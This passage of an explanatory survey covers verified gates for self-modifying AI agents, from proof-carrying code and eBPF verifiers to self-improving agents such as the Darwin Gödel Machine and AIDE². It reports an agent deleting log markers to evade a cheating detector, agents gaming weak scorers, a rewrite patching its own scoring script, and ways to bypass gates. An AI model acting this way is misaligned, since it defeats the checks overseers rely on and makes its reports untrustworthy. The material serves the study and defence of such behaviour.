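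A similar chain on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, made 42 moves to a new ball in 200 training steps. It used estimated constants, and a simple safety test found no violations. But Scrivens ran a stricter test of 50 prompts and found 20 violations that the simpler test had missed. The verifier can preserve only what the slow test measures, and this test measured safety poorly.

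Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints, so the theory and the experiments come from the same person. The main theorem assumes that safe and unsafe proposals each follow a fixed distribution. An agent that rewrites the part that generates its proposals changes those distributions. It may learn to propose changes that are easier to judge, or changes that fool the gate. Scrivens extends the bound to changing distributions if the difference between safe and unsafe proposals stays limited and the risk falls fast enough, but nothing guarantees that a real agent will meet these conditions.

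### Systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can predict whether safety will survive the next self-modification. The argument depends on several assumptions. A fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and programs that compute the same thing have successors that compute the same thing. A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor. At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

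Under these assumptions, some programs keep the same safety status after the change and others don't, and whether a program does depends only on what it computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every program. The payment limit doesn't meet one of the assumptions, because a program that never pays anyone is safe. But the proof needs only one program that keeps its status and one that doesn't, so it works without that assumption. The assumption about equivalent programs matters more. A rule such as "delete the tenth line" violates it, because two programs that make identical payments may have different tenth lines.

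Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will stay safe, but this doesn't follow. In his example, a program is safe if it finishes on every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is right about all of them.

The conclusion does hold for some modifications. Suppose a change doubles every payment, and a program runs some other program M and then pays 60 units. The program is safe before the change. Afterwards it makes an unsafe payment of 120 units, but only if M finishes, so predicting whether it stays safe means solving the halting problem.

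Gumbau Mezquita also claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This claim, too, depends on the rule for modifications. If the payment agent installs only programs with a capping line, no safe program has an unsafe successor, yet the agent may keep changing how it reads invoices or whom it pays. He accepts that restricting modifications avoids his theorem, and regards the loss of generality as the tradeoff.

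He also doesn't think a second AI system could supervise the first. The supervisor would have to be equally general to analyse everything the first system might do, and if it also modified itself, it would need its own supervisor. The argument depends on the supervisor being able to change. A small, fixed checker that requires a proof from the agent doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, but the agent then has to give up safe actions when it can't find a short enough proof.

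### Limiting what a learner can become

A gate can also restrict how complex an agent becomes. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that may change the set of predictors it can learn. They measure the set's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples to which its predictors can assign every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For straight lines dividing points on a plane, this number is 3. A learner with a very large capacity can fit almost any data, so a good fit is weak evidence that it will be right about new cases.

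The main result is that the agent keeps its guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever distribution the data come from, exactly when a single upper limit covers the capacity of every set it can reach by modifying itself. An agent that keeps accepting more capacity in return for a better fit can lose this guarantee, even though each change looks sensible at the time.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. The new predictor must belong to a family whose capacity is at most K, and its error on a separate validation set must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the current predictor's. Here ε limits how far the measured error of any predictor in the family is likely to be from its true error, and τ is the improvement the gate requires. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The measured and true results therefore can't keep moving in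 opposite directions, as they did in the series with six tasks.

This protection requires a lot of data. The margin ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n) for n validation examples. With a constant of 1, a capacity K of 100, and 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.1, so the measured error has to fall by more than 20 percentage points before the gate accepts a change.

The gate can also accept only a limited number of changes. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 20%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most ten changes. The gate therefore cannot meet Scrivens's requirement of infinitely many acceptances unless the limits change. Wang and colleagues suggest raising K as the agent gathers more data.

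In one of their simulations, an agent with this gate reached a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that kept increasing its capacity. They acknowledge that modern neural networks often work well with far more capacity than the theory would allow, but argue that the risk builds up over hundreds of modifications. Their small experiments don't settle how serious this risk is for large models.

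The guarantee assumes that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the validation examples are separate from the training data, and that the designers choose K, ε and τ before seeing the validation examples. A helper script that copied validation examples into the training data would violate these conditions without changing the gate. Even when all the conditions hold, the gate limits only the average error, so a payment program that overpays on one invoice in a thousand could still pass.

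## What a verified code gate requires

A gate that checks each new payment program can keep the agent within its limit only if no change to the agent can bypass the gate. The start, step and safety conditions of the proof by induction describe a real machine, so they can be false if the machine can do something the proof left out.

### Eight requirements

| Requirement | Where the proof needs it | What can happen without it |
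|---|---|---|
| A precise safety policy | Nobody can prove a vague invariant | The rule limits single payments, and a program sends a supplier 5,000 units as 50 payments of 100 |
| A small, sound checker | The step condition for installations | A bug in the checker lets a faulty proof through |
| No route to execution around the gate | The step condition for everything else | A helper script overwrites the payment program |
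| The code that runs is the code the gate checked, including its libraries and compiler | A proof is about one particular program | A library update removes the cap |
| New code returns to the gate | A checked program may itself produce programs | The payment program runs a formula that a supplier sent |
| Accepted code cannot alter the gate | The invariant's clause about the gate | One accepted program switches the gate off for the next |
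| Rejection when the check runs out of time | An unfinished check proves nothing | The agent installs a program because the gate was slow to reject it |
| A trusted state to return to | The start condition, after any failure | Nobody knows which version was the last good one |

A gate can easily check one version of a program while the agent runs another. Suppose the gate reads a new payment program from a file and approves it, and the agent opens the same file a second later to install it. If a script changes the file within that second, the agent installs unchecked code. The gate can prevent this by copying the program to memory that the agent can't write to, then checking and installing the copy.

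A payment program also depends on its settings and libraries, and usually on a compiler. If the capping line calls a library function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a faulty update to that function can remove the cap without changing the program's text. The proof therefore has to cover a specific version of each of these parts, and a change to any of them counts as a rewrite and needs a new check.

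A program can also acquire new code after it passes the check. A payment program might evaluate discount formulas from a spreadsheet, and if the formula language is rich enough, each formula is a small program. The gate can either reject every program that can run data as code or require such programs to submit each new piece of code for checking before running it.

Treating a timeout as a rejection also stops anyone from getting a bad program through by making it slow to check.

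### Proof-carrying code

Finding a safety proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, based a gate on this difference. They considered an operating system kernel that runs untrusted users' programs inside itself, where a bad program could overwrite anything. In their method, called proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe.

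1. The consumer, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, the safety predicate, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe. It also contains the rules that proofs may use, and a precondition stating what the consumer guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The producer works out the predicate for a program, proves it, and sends the machine code and the proof together.
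3. The consumer works out the predicate again from the machine code it has received, and checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly this formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the code without any further safety checks.

The procedure for finding the predicate works backwards from the end of the program. In a version for payments, the instruction "pay x" would require x ≤ 100. Take a program that reads an amount x, sets x to 100 if it is larger, and then pays x. If the program has just set x to 100, the requirement becomes 100 ≤ 100. If it has left x alone, the requirement is still x ≤ 100. The predicate for the whole program is therefore

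for every x: (x > 100 → 100 ≤ 100) and (x ≤ 100 → x ≤ 100),

which takes only a few lines to prove. Without the cap, the predicate would be "for every x, x ≤ 100". That is false, so sound rules can't prove it.

The consumer derives the predicate from the code it received, so tampering can't get unsafe code accepted. If someone alters the code, the predicate usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If a proof still fits, the altered code is safe too. A digital signature is much weaker because it shows only where the code came from. Necula and Lee point out that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one, so an agent's signature on its own new program would be no evidence that the program is safe.

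### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers alone and jump only forwards. The ban on backward jumps guarantees that the filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha, a processor of the time.

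| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

On 200,000 packets recorded at Carnegie Mellon University, these filters ran about ten times as fast as filters for the standard BSD Packet Filter, which interpreted and checked each instruction as it ran. They were also about 25% faster than versions with extra memory checks. The TCP filter made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter, or just over a second of traffic on that network, and after 28,000 packets when compared with the version with memory checks.

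The checker was about five pages of C. The program that found the proofs usually took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and a programmer sometimes had to help it with facts about arithmetic. A mistake in this program could not make the kernel accept unsafe code, because the kernel relied only on its own checker.

None of the four filters contains a loop. Necula and Lee also verified a 39-instruction routine that does, but they had to write a loop invariant by hand, which is a condition that is true at the start of each pass through the loop. They regarded the need for such invariants as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. The experiment shows that checking a proof takes little computation for very small programs and a simple property, but it doesn't show that anyone can find proofs for large programs.

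The producer can often make a proof easier by adding a check that runs with the program. The payment agent's capping line, for example, takes almost no time to run, and with it the agent no longer has to prove anything about how the rest of the program arrives at an amount.

Proof-carrying code provides a precise policy and a small checker. It also checks the machine code itself, so the consumer doesn't have to trust the producer's compiler. If the policy forbids writing outside the scratch area, accepted code can't alter the gate. But the designers of the surrounding system have to ensure that all code goes through the check, because the method can't.

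### Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

Proofs about programs usually assume that the code in memory stays the same while it runs. Necula and Lee could assume this because their filters wrote only to the scratch area, which the processor never ran as code. *Certified self-modifying code* (Cai, Shao and Vaynberg, 2007) dropped the assumption and treated code in memory as ordinary data.

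Suppose memory cell 50 holds the payment program's instruction "reduce x to 100 if it is larger", and an earlier instruction may replace it with "reduce x to 90 if it is larger". If the proof treats cell 50 like any other variable, it can track what the cell contains when the processor reaches it and show that x is at most 100 either way. Tracking all of memory this way would soon become unmanageable, so Shao and colleagues use local reasoning, in which the proof for each piece of code mentions only the memory that piece uses, and all other memory stays unchanged.

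A different approach is to verify the program that generates the new code. Myreen, in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, did this for a compiler that translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Once the compiler is proved correct, its output needs no separate check. A payment agent could do the same by building its programs only with a verified generator that always adds the cap. A language model that writes payment programs freely is not such a generator, so a gate has to check each program it writes.

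Myreen also included the processor's instruction cache in the proof. This cache holds copies of recently used instructions, so the processor may run an old instruction after the program has replaced it in memory. Even a gate that reads every byte of memory might then check code that differs from what the processor runs.

Proofs of this kind still take a lot of work. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) extends an existing tool for analysing machine code to handle code that alters some of its own instructions. It gives a detailed proof for a toy program, but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs other software while that software runs. These proofs show that self-modification does not in itself prevent verification, but they cover particular programs whose changes could be studied in advance. An agent that writes new programs every day needs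 proofs that it can produce automatically.

### Checkers in use

The BSD Packet Filter has since grown into eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel for tasks such as networking and monitoring. Before a program may run, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks that it uses only permitted memory and always finishes. This gate is in everyday use and has a long record of mistakes.

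*Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counted 56 publicly recorded vulnerabilities related to eBPF between 2010 and 2023, most of them in the verifier. *SafeBPF* (2024) found that 28 of 41 eBPF vulnerabilities concerned memory safety, one of the main properties the verifier is meant to guarantee. Programs that the verifier accepts share the kernel's memory and run without further memory checks, so a single verifier error may expose all of the kernel's memory.

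The mistakes happen partly because users want the gate to accept more programs. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that an overly cautious verifier would reject many valid programs, and that the verifier has to finish within a fixed limit. To save time, it skips paths through a program that seem redundant, and an error in this shortcut can make it skip an unsafe path. The verifier is also large and changes with every kernel release.

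*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. The first takes u bytes, and the second may use the remaining 800 − u, so together they always fit. But the verifier tracks each length only as a range. Both u and 800 − u lie between 0 and 800, so those ranges allow a total of up to 1,600 bytes.

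Two recent projects use proof-carrying code to let such programs through. When the verifier can't establish a safety condition, it generates a formula that would have to hold for the program to violate the condition. A solver outside the kernel then proves that the formula is contradictory, and a small checker inside the kernel confirms the proof. For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes.

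The gate's safety then depends on the checker. In one of these projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework, the checker is about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while trying to describe it formally. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, it accepted some steps without checking them, and some errors made it access memory it shouldn't. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past the kernel's safety check.

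They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved it correct. They first described the checker as a simple program in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula is contradictory. Then they proved that a C version behaves like this description and makes no memory errors. Keel also starts with a time budget and a memory budget, each proportional to the size of the input, and rejects a proof that uses up either. On 1,891 test proofs, it accepted every one that the old checker accepted and 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected. It was also about 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

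Keel still relies on the old verifier to produce the right formula, and a correct proof of the wrong formula gives no protection. Its trusted base also includes the definitions of computer arithmetic, the descriptions of the C language and the kernel's functions, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler.

Even a perfect verifier would not be enough. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) studied faults from 2016 to 2025, using public vulnerability records, the kernel's record of repairs and reports from automatic testing. The largest share of faults arose while accepted programs were running and using other parts of the kernel, with fewer in the verifier. The difference from the earlier counts may come from the sources, since developers repair many faults that never receive a public vulnerability number. Chen and colleagues also treat the compiler that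 translates accepted programs into machine code as a separate boundary. If it translates a program incorrectly, the processor runs code that the verifier did not approve.

Linux distributions have responded mainly by limiting who may submit programs. According to *SafeBPF*, most turn eBPF off by default for unprivileged users. A payment agent can't rely on this defence, because it submits the programs itself. But it can also confine accepted programs, so that an error in the gate doesn't expose everything.

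### Clean source code and a bad compiler

Keel's reliance on a C compiler is a real risk, for reasons that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a C compiler with two hidden alterations. One added a secret password to the Unix login program when the compiler compiled it. The other added both alterations to any C compiler it compiled.

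Once such a compiler exists, its maker can delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler, which produces a login program with the secret password. Someone could read every line of source code for both programs without finding anything wrong.

The payment agent's gate could fail in the same way. If an unchecked script alters the compiler, a gate that engineers later rebuild from clean source code may accept everything. The engineers need a compiler the script could never access, or a saved copy of the compiled gate.

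Verifying the machine code is safer. Proof-carrying code does this for the programs that a gate examines, and Davis and Myreen did it for Milawa's original checker. Necula and Lee note that their checker is simple enough that a programmer who distrusts it could write another. If engineers wrote two checkers independently, compiled them with unrelated compilers and installed only programs that both accept, a hidden alteration could let a bad program through only if it were in both checkers. The processor would still be part of the trusted base.

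### A release gate for self-improving agents

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* describes a system from July 2026 that applies many of these requirements to agents built on language models. Every action the model proposes goes to a control layer. If the layer allows the action, it issues a single-use token for that action only. The programs that carry out actions reject any request without a matching token. In the payment agent, the connection to the bank would be such a program.

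The system may also propose changes to its own policy, such as a different threshold or a newly blocked category of action. The format for these proposals cannot refer to the programs that evaluate them. A change that makes the policy stricter takes effect automatically if it passes the tests, but one that makes the policy looser always needs a person's approval. The control software determines which kind of change it is, regardless of how the proposer describes it. Each proposal must also predict its effects, and the system drops it if the measured effects differ. In one demonstration, the system lowered the threshold at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59.

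Under this rule, every automatic change keeps the policy at least as strict as the last one a person approved, so that condition is inductive. But unattended changes can only add restrictions, so the agent may gradually stop doing anything useful. Some changes are neither stricter nor looser overall, such as lowering the limit for one supplier and raising it for another. Those should go to a person.

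The system's author, Deepak Soni, checked the control layer by describing it as a small model and having a program visit all 291 states the model can reach. The program found no state in which an action took place without a valid token, a token worked twice, or an action took place after a supervisor's order to stop. Soni also built broken versions of the model, each allowing one of these violations. The program had to find the violation in each version, and did so in 4, 5 and 8 steps.

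These broken models are a good idea because a buggy checker might approve everything. Testing the eBPF Certificate Framework's checker with a false proof for every rule might have revealed that it skipped some steps.

Soni built the system, wrote its tests and graded the results, and calls this a basic limitation. The proof also covers only the small model, so it could miss a fault that appears only with more actions or tokens than the model contains. Soni replayed a million records of the system's behaviour, and all of them fitted the model, but the records were synthetic. A summary table lists six invariants beside the 291 states, although Soni names only three when describing the search.

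A learned component outside the model scores how risky each action is. If it gives a payment of 5,000 units a low score, the control layer may issue a valid token, and the payment then goes out. None of the three checked invariants fails, because they require every action to pass through the control layer but don't require the layer's decision to be correct. In a test with hostile text, the system blocked all 432 attacks. This is encouraging, but even for attacks of exactly this kind, the result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 0.7% at the 95% confidence level.

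A similar gate decides which changes to the agent's own abilities to keep. It requires a real gain on tests whose answers the system can verify, and ignores the model's stated confidence. Soni checked the gate's rules on all 72 combinations of inputs in the model. However, the rules cover when to accept an improvement and assume the test results are correct.

### The dispute over specifications

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that gates based on proofs could control AI systems far more capable than people. Their plan includes proof-carrying code. A very capable system might find programs and proofs that no human could find, but a small checker could still confirm the proofs. People would then have to trust only the checker and the rule it enforces, without understanding the system that wrote the program.

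In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues say that such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that can show that the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier's result may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

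Critics mostly doubt that anyone can write the model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of what happens there. The payment limit is easy to state because an order to the bank includes the amount. A rule such as "never help anyone commit fraud" would need formal definitions of who a supplier really is, what counts as delivery and what counts as a lie.

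Work on machine code shows how hard it is to choose what a model should include. Necula and Lee left the processor's cache and timing out of their model because a complete one would have been very complex and hard to trust. This did no harm for packet filters, but Myreen's compiler writes new instructions as it runs, so its proof had to include the instruction cache. What a model can safely leave out therefore depends on the program and the property being proved. Nobody knows what it can leave out for a property such as "this system never causes a disaster".

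Supporters can reply that a specification could rule out a few terrible outcomes without containing everything people value, and that a cautious model could allow for everything that might plausibly happen instead of predicting what will. This works well when a system can do serious harm only through a few channels that the designers can describe exactly. The payment agent mostly acts through orders to a bank, so a proof about those orders covers a great deal. For a system that advises people or does research, much of the danger comes from what people do with its output, so a proof about the output would cover much less.

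### What a gate can check now

| Subject | What a gate can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The program writes only to its permitted area | Whether it writes the right values |
| Permissions | The program uses only the files, tools and network addresses it has permission to use | Whether it uses them for a good purpose |
| Running time | The program has no loops, or a budget stops it | Whether it finishes its work before then |
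| Spending | Each order, and the total per supplier, stays within a limit | Whether the company owes the money |

These checks all cover what a program does with numbers, addresses and permissions, which a computer can represent exactly. A gate can't yet verify that an invoice is genuine, that a language model will always read it correctly, or that a successor will serve its owner's interests in new situations.

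Enforcing a property that a gate can check sometimes limits the damage when a property it can't check is violated. Suppose the payment agent may pay each supplier at most 1,000 units a month, and only a person can add suppliers. A dishonest supplier who sends 50 false invoices for 100 units each can collect at most 1,000 units in a month instead of 5,000, even though the gate never detects the fraud. The invariant must also protect the running totals, because a new payment program that reset them to zero could pay each supplier another 1,000 units that month.

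## What has happened in AI systems that rewrite their own code

Most working agents that rewrite themselves rely on test scores instead of proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code this way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system from the company Weco in which one research agent repeatedly rewrites another. Ganesan's Infinity Machine is newer than both.

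| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | What a new version has to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's own code, including its tools and workflow | the language models, and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next | it runs and can still edit code |
| AIDE² | the research agent's search method, memory and prompts | the language models, and the rule for accepting a rewrite | a higher average score on hidden tests than any earlier version |
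| Infinity Machine | prompts, tools, skills, memory, and the procedure for proposing changes | the kernel, which contains the gate and the scoring programs | no clear loss on two sets of tasks, and limits on cost and on the number of changed files |

### Gains without proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent that can run commands and overwrite whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, chooses a feature to add, and writes it into a copy of its code. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that such a change will help, since a new testing tool might help the agent in one set-up and hinder it in another.

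The system tries each new version on 10 coding tasks and, if the version can still edit code, on 50 more. It keeps every working version, even one that scores worse than its parent, because a later version may build on it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that extends this idea by judging an agent partly by how well its descendants do.

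After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it received from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents were also better at modifying code. The gains held with another language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used during the run, the rewritten agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19%.

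These tests can miss any harm that doesn't lower the score. A version that solved more tasks but also copied private files would have stayed in the archive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ran everything in sandboxes with time limits. They found no sign of malicious behaviour, but one experiment produced a clear case of cheating.

### A check that relied on the agent's own log

When its context became very long, the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes reported running tests that it hadn't run, writing out the command and a list of passed tests as plain text. Zhang and colleagues tried to have the system fix this by rewriting its own code.

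To make false reports detectable, the agent's code added special markers to the log every time a tool was actually used. A model that imitated earlier log entries would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed the imitation. Each version of the agent received a score between 0 and 2, averaged over three coding tasks. The agents couldn't see the program that looked for the markers.

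One version reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent test results, but its text no longer contained anything the detector would recognise. Another version reached 1.67 without cheating, so choosing by score alone would have selected the version that cheated.

The agent got past the detector by changing the log that the detector read, without changing the detector itself. The payment agent would have the same weakness if its gate looked for overpayments in a ledger that the payment program writes. Protecting the gate therefore means protecting the data it reads as well as its code. Hiding the detector did help, since Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when the agents could read it.

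### Hidden scores

In AIDE², the research agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the system grades its final answer on separate, hidden data. The system accepts a rewrite only if the average grade beats the best so far. In an eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

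Keeping the best of a hundred noisy grades favours lucky versions, so the final grade probably overstates the improvement. Srikanth and colleagues note that one false acceptance can also skew the rest of the search, because every later rewrite builds on it. They therefore tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The improvement in ability looks real, because the final agent beat the original on all four and matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent.

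How far the system improves itself is less clear. In the main run, Weco's human-designed agent proposed every rewrite and itself stayed the same. In another experiment, a rewritten agent from that run proposed changes to copies of itself. After 50 steps, its three runs averaged a grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent proposed the changes. Srikanth and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive.

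The final agent also contains a patch for one of the hidden scoring scripts. The script crashed on every test case if a solution failed one, and the patch prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it, which seems fair. But the patch also seems to mean that a rewrite could affect how the gate scored it, even with the score hidden from the agent. With the same access, another patch might have counted failed cases as passed.

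### Mistakes in the scoring programs

The Infinity Machine's kernel is meant to rule out such patches. Before running any tests, its gate rejects any change that touches the kernel's files, even by one byte. Ganesan states this rule but doesn't describe an edit that it stopped. He saw no attempt to read the hidden tests or escape from a sandbox, but he didn't search the records systematically for one.

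The gate has evaluated only one change that the system derived from its own experience, a set of four notes for future runs. One note advised trying a narrow idea for 60 seconds before committing much to it. The notes raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the score on the other unchanged, but the gate rejected them because they doubled the cost. All of Ganesan's discoveries therefore come from the original agent, and nobody knows how well the gate would work over hundreds of changes.

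The search agents tested the scoring programs much harder, and exploited weak scorers four times. In one task, an agent had to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. It went from five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants, which the scorer didn't count. In a search for planets, the scorer set no limit on signals that appeared only once or twice, and an agent submitted 279 of them.

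In two of the four cases, the agents openly described what they were doing, so reading their notes would have exposed the problem early. In the main set of tasks, 39 runs beat their starting solution, but in eight of them at least part of the gain came from a scorer that Ganesan later corrected.

A fault can also survive several checks. In one fully automatic run, an agent chose the problem of sorting 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible and wrote the scoring task itself. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent mistakenly reversed the scale, so 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The kernel checked that the program counted correctly, but not that better solutions scored higher. A second agent, assigned to find flaws, treated the scale's direction as correct. The agent that wrote the final report identified a wrong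 number but not its cause.

No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the mistake did no harm. In another run, the same kind of audit correctly rejected a task because its "record" was out of date.

*Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for other agents' work and improves itself in a similar loop. A mechanical check rejects edits that name a particular task or benchmark. An edit then has to bring the system's verdicts closer to the official ones on a separate set of tasks. Over 32 rounds, only four edits survived. These checks are fairly strict, but with so many attempts they can still accept an edit that scored well by chance, and they can't detect errors in the official verdicts.

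### Safety after learning from experience

An agent can become less safe without cheating on any test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such unintended harmful changes, which they call misevolution, in agents that changed their own memory, workflow, tools or model.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of programming tasks three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. Its model stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before these tasks and 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. An instruction to treat the summaries only as a reference reduced that share to 13.1%.

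Optimising an agent's workflow for programming tasks had a similar effect, cutting its refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three answers, then combined them or chose among them. This looked harmless, but the second step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one. Models that trained on problems they had generated themselves also became less safe. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

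The decline was gradual in the models that trained themselves, but a memory can change an agent suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for about 60 rounds and then became much less safe. Shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions, so the example is better evidence of how such a change can happen than of how often it does.

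In the tool tests, agents received a harmless task that called for a new tool, then a similar task in which careless use could cause damage. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the tool had a security flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. Agents might be just as careless when writing new code for each task, so the figure doesn't show that reusing tools makes them less safe.

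Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether memories of harmless tasks alone can weaken an agent's safety. They let agents built on seven models collect such memories, then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons. To check whether a longer prompt alone could explain the rise, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length for five of the models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on a benchmark of web browser tasks.

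| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore matters, not just their length. Zhao and colleagues explain that agents learn from the memories how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. Part of the effect is greater skill. In 18% to 39% of the cases where an agent had become unsafe on a benchmark of household tasks, depending on the model, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could finish a harmful task that it would previously have failed. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

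Harm can also pass from one session to another through a saved skill. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to set up a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. When somebody else later asks for the standard set-up, the agent sends out the private settings again.

One study tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. Each series of tasks had nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Because nearly half the tasks were malicious, these results measure how readily harm spreads once someone has planted it, not how often it arises in ordinary use.

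Mao and colleagues then added a gate. A model checks each skill when the agent saves it and removes the parts that look dangerous. The system later avoids or deletes skills with a bad record. In one agent, this cut the share of tasks in the new session that resulted in harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. Even at 4.0%, if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one harmful result would reach 50% after 17 tasks.

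### Less reward hacking in AIDE²

Self-rewriting can also move behaviour in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² for reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors and could see how fast each one ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in training real neural networks. They counted a program as reward hacking if it had seemed more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up or crashed during training.

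The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for one from the middle of the run, and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for Weco's human-designed agent. An earlier newsletter, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), reported a fall from 63% to 34%, so the figures changed between Weco's July announcement and the September paper, though the rate fell in both.

The test covered only 38 combinations of program and network, and the number of reward hacking cases fell from 21 to 12. The difference between the final agent's 12 cases and the human-designed agent's 15 could easily be chance. The measure can also mislead, because an agent that never made anything faster would have a reward hacking rate of zero, and an honest program that happened to work badly in training would count as a hack.

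The Innermost Loop attributes the fall to the hidden scores, but Srikanth and colleagues haven't identified which rewrites caused it. They mention several new safeguards in the final agent. One penalised suspiciously high scores but never changed which solution the agent chose. Another reminded the model in every coding prompt that hidden data would decide its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. That reminder and the new search method may each explain some of the improvement.

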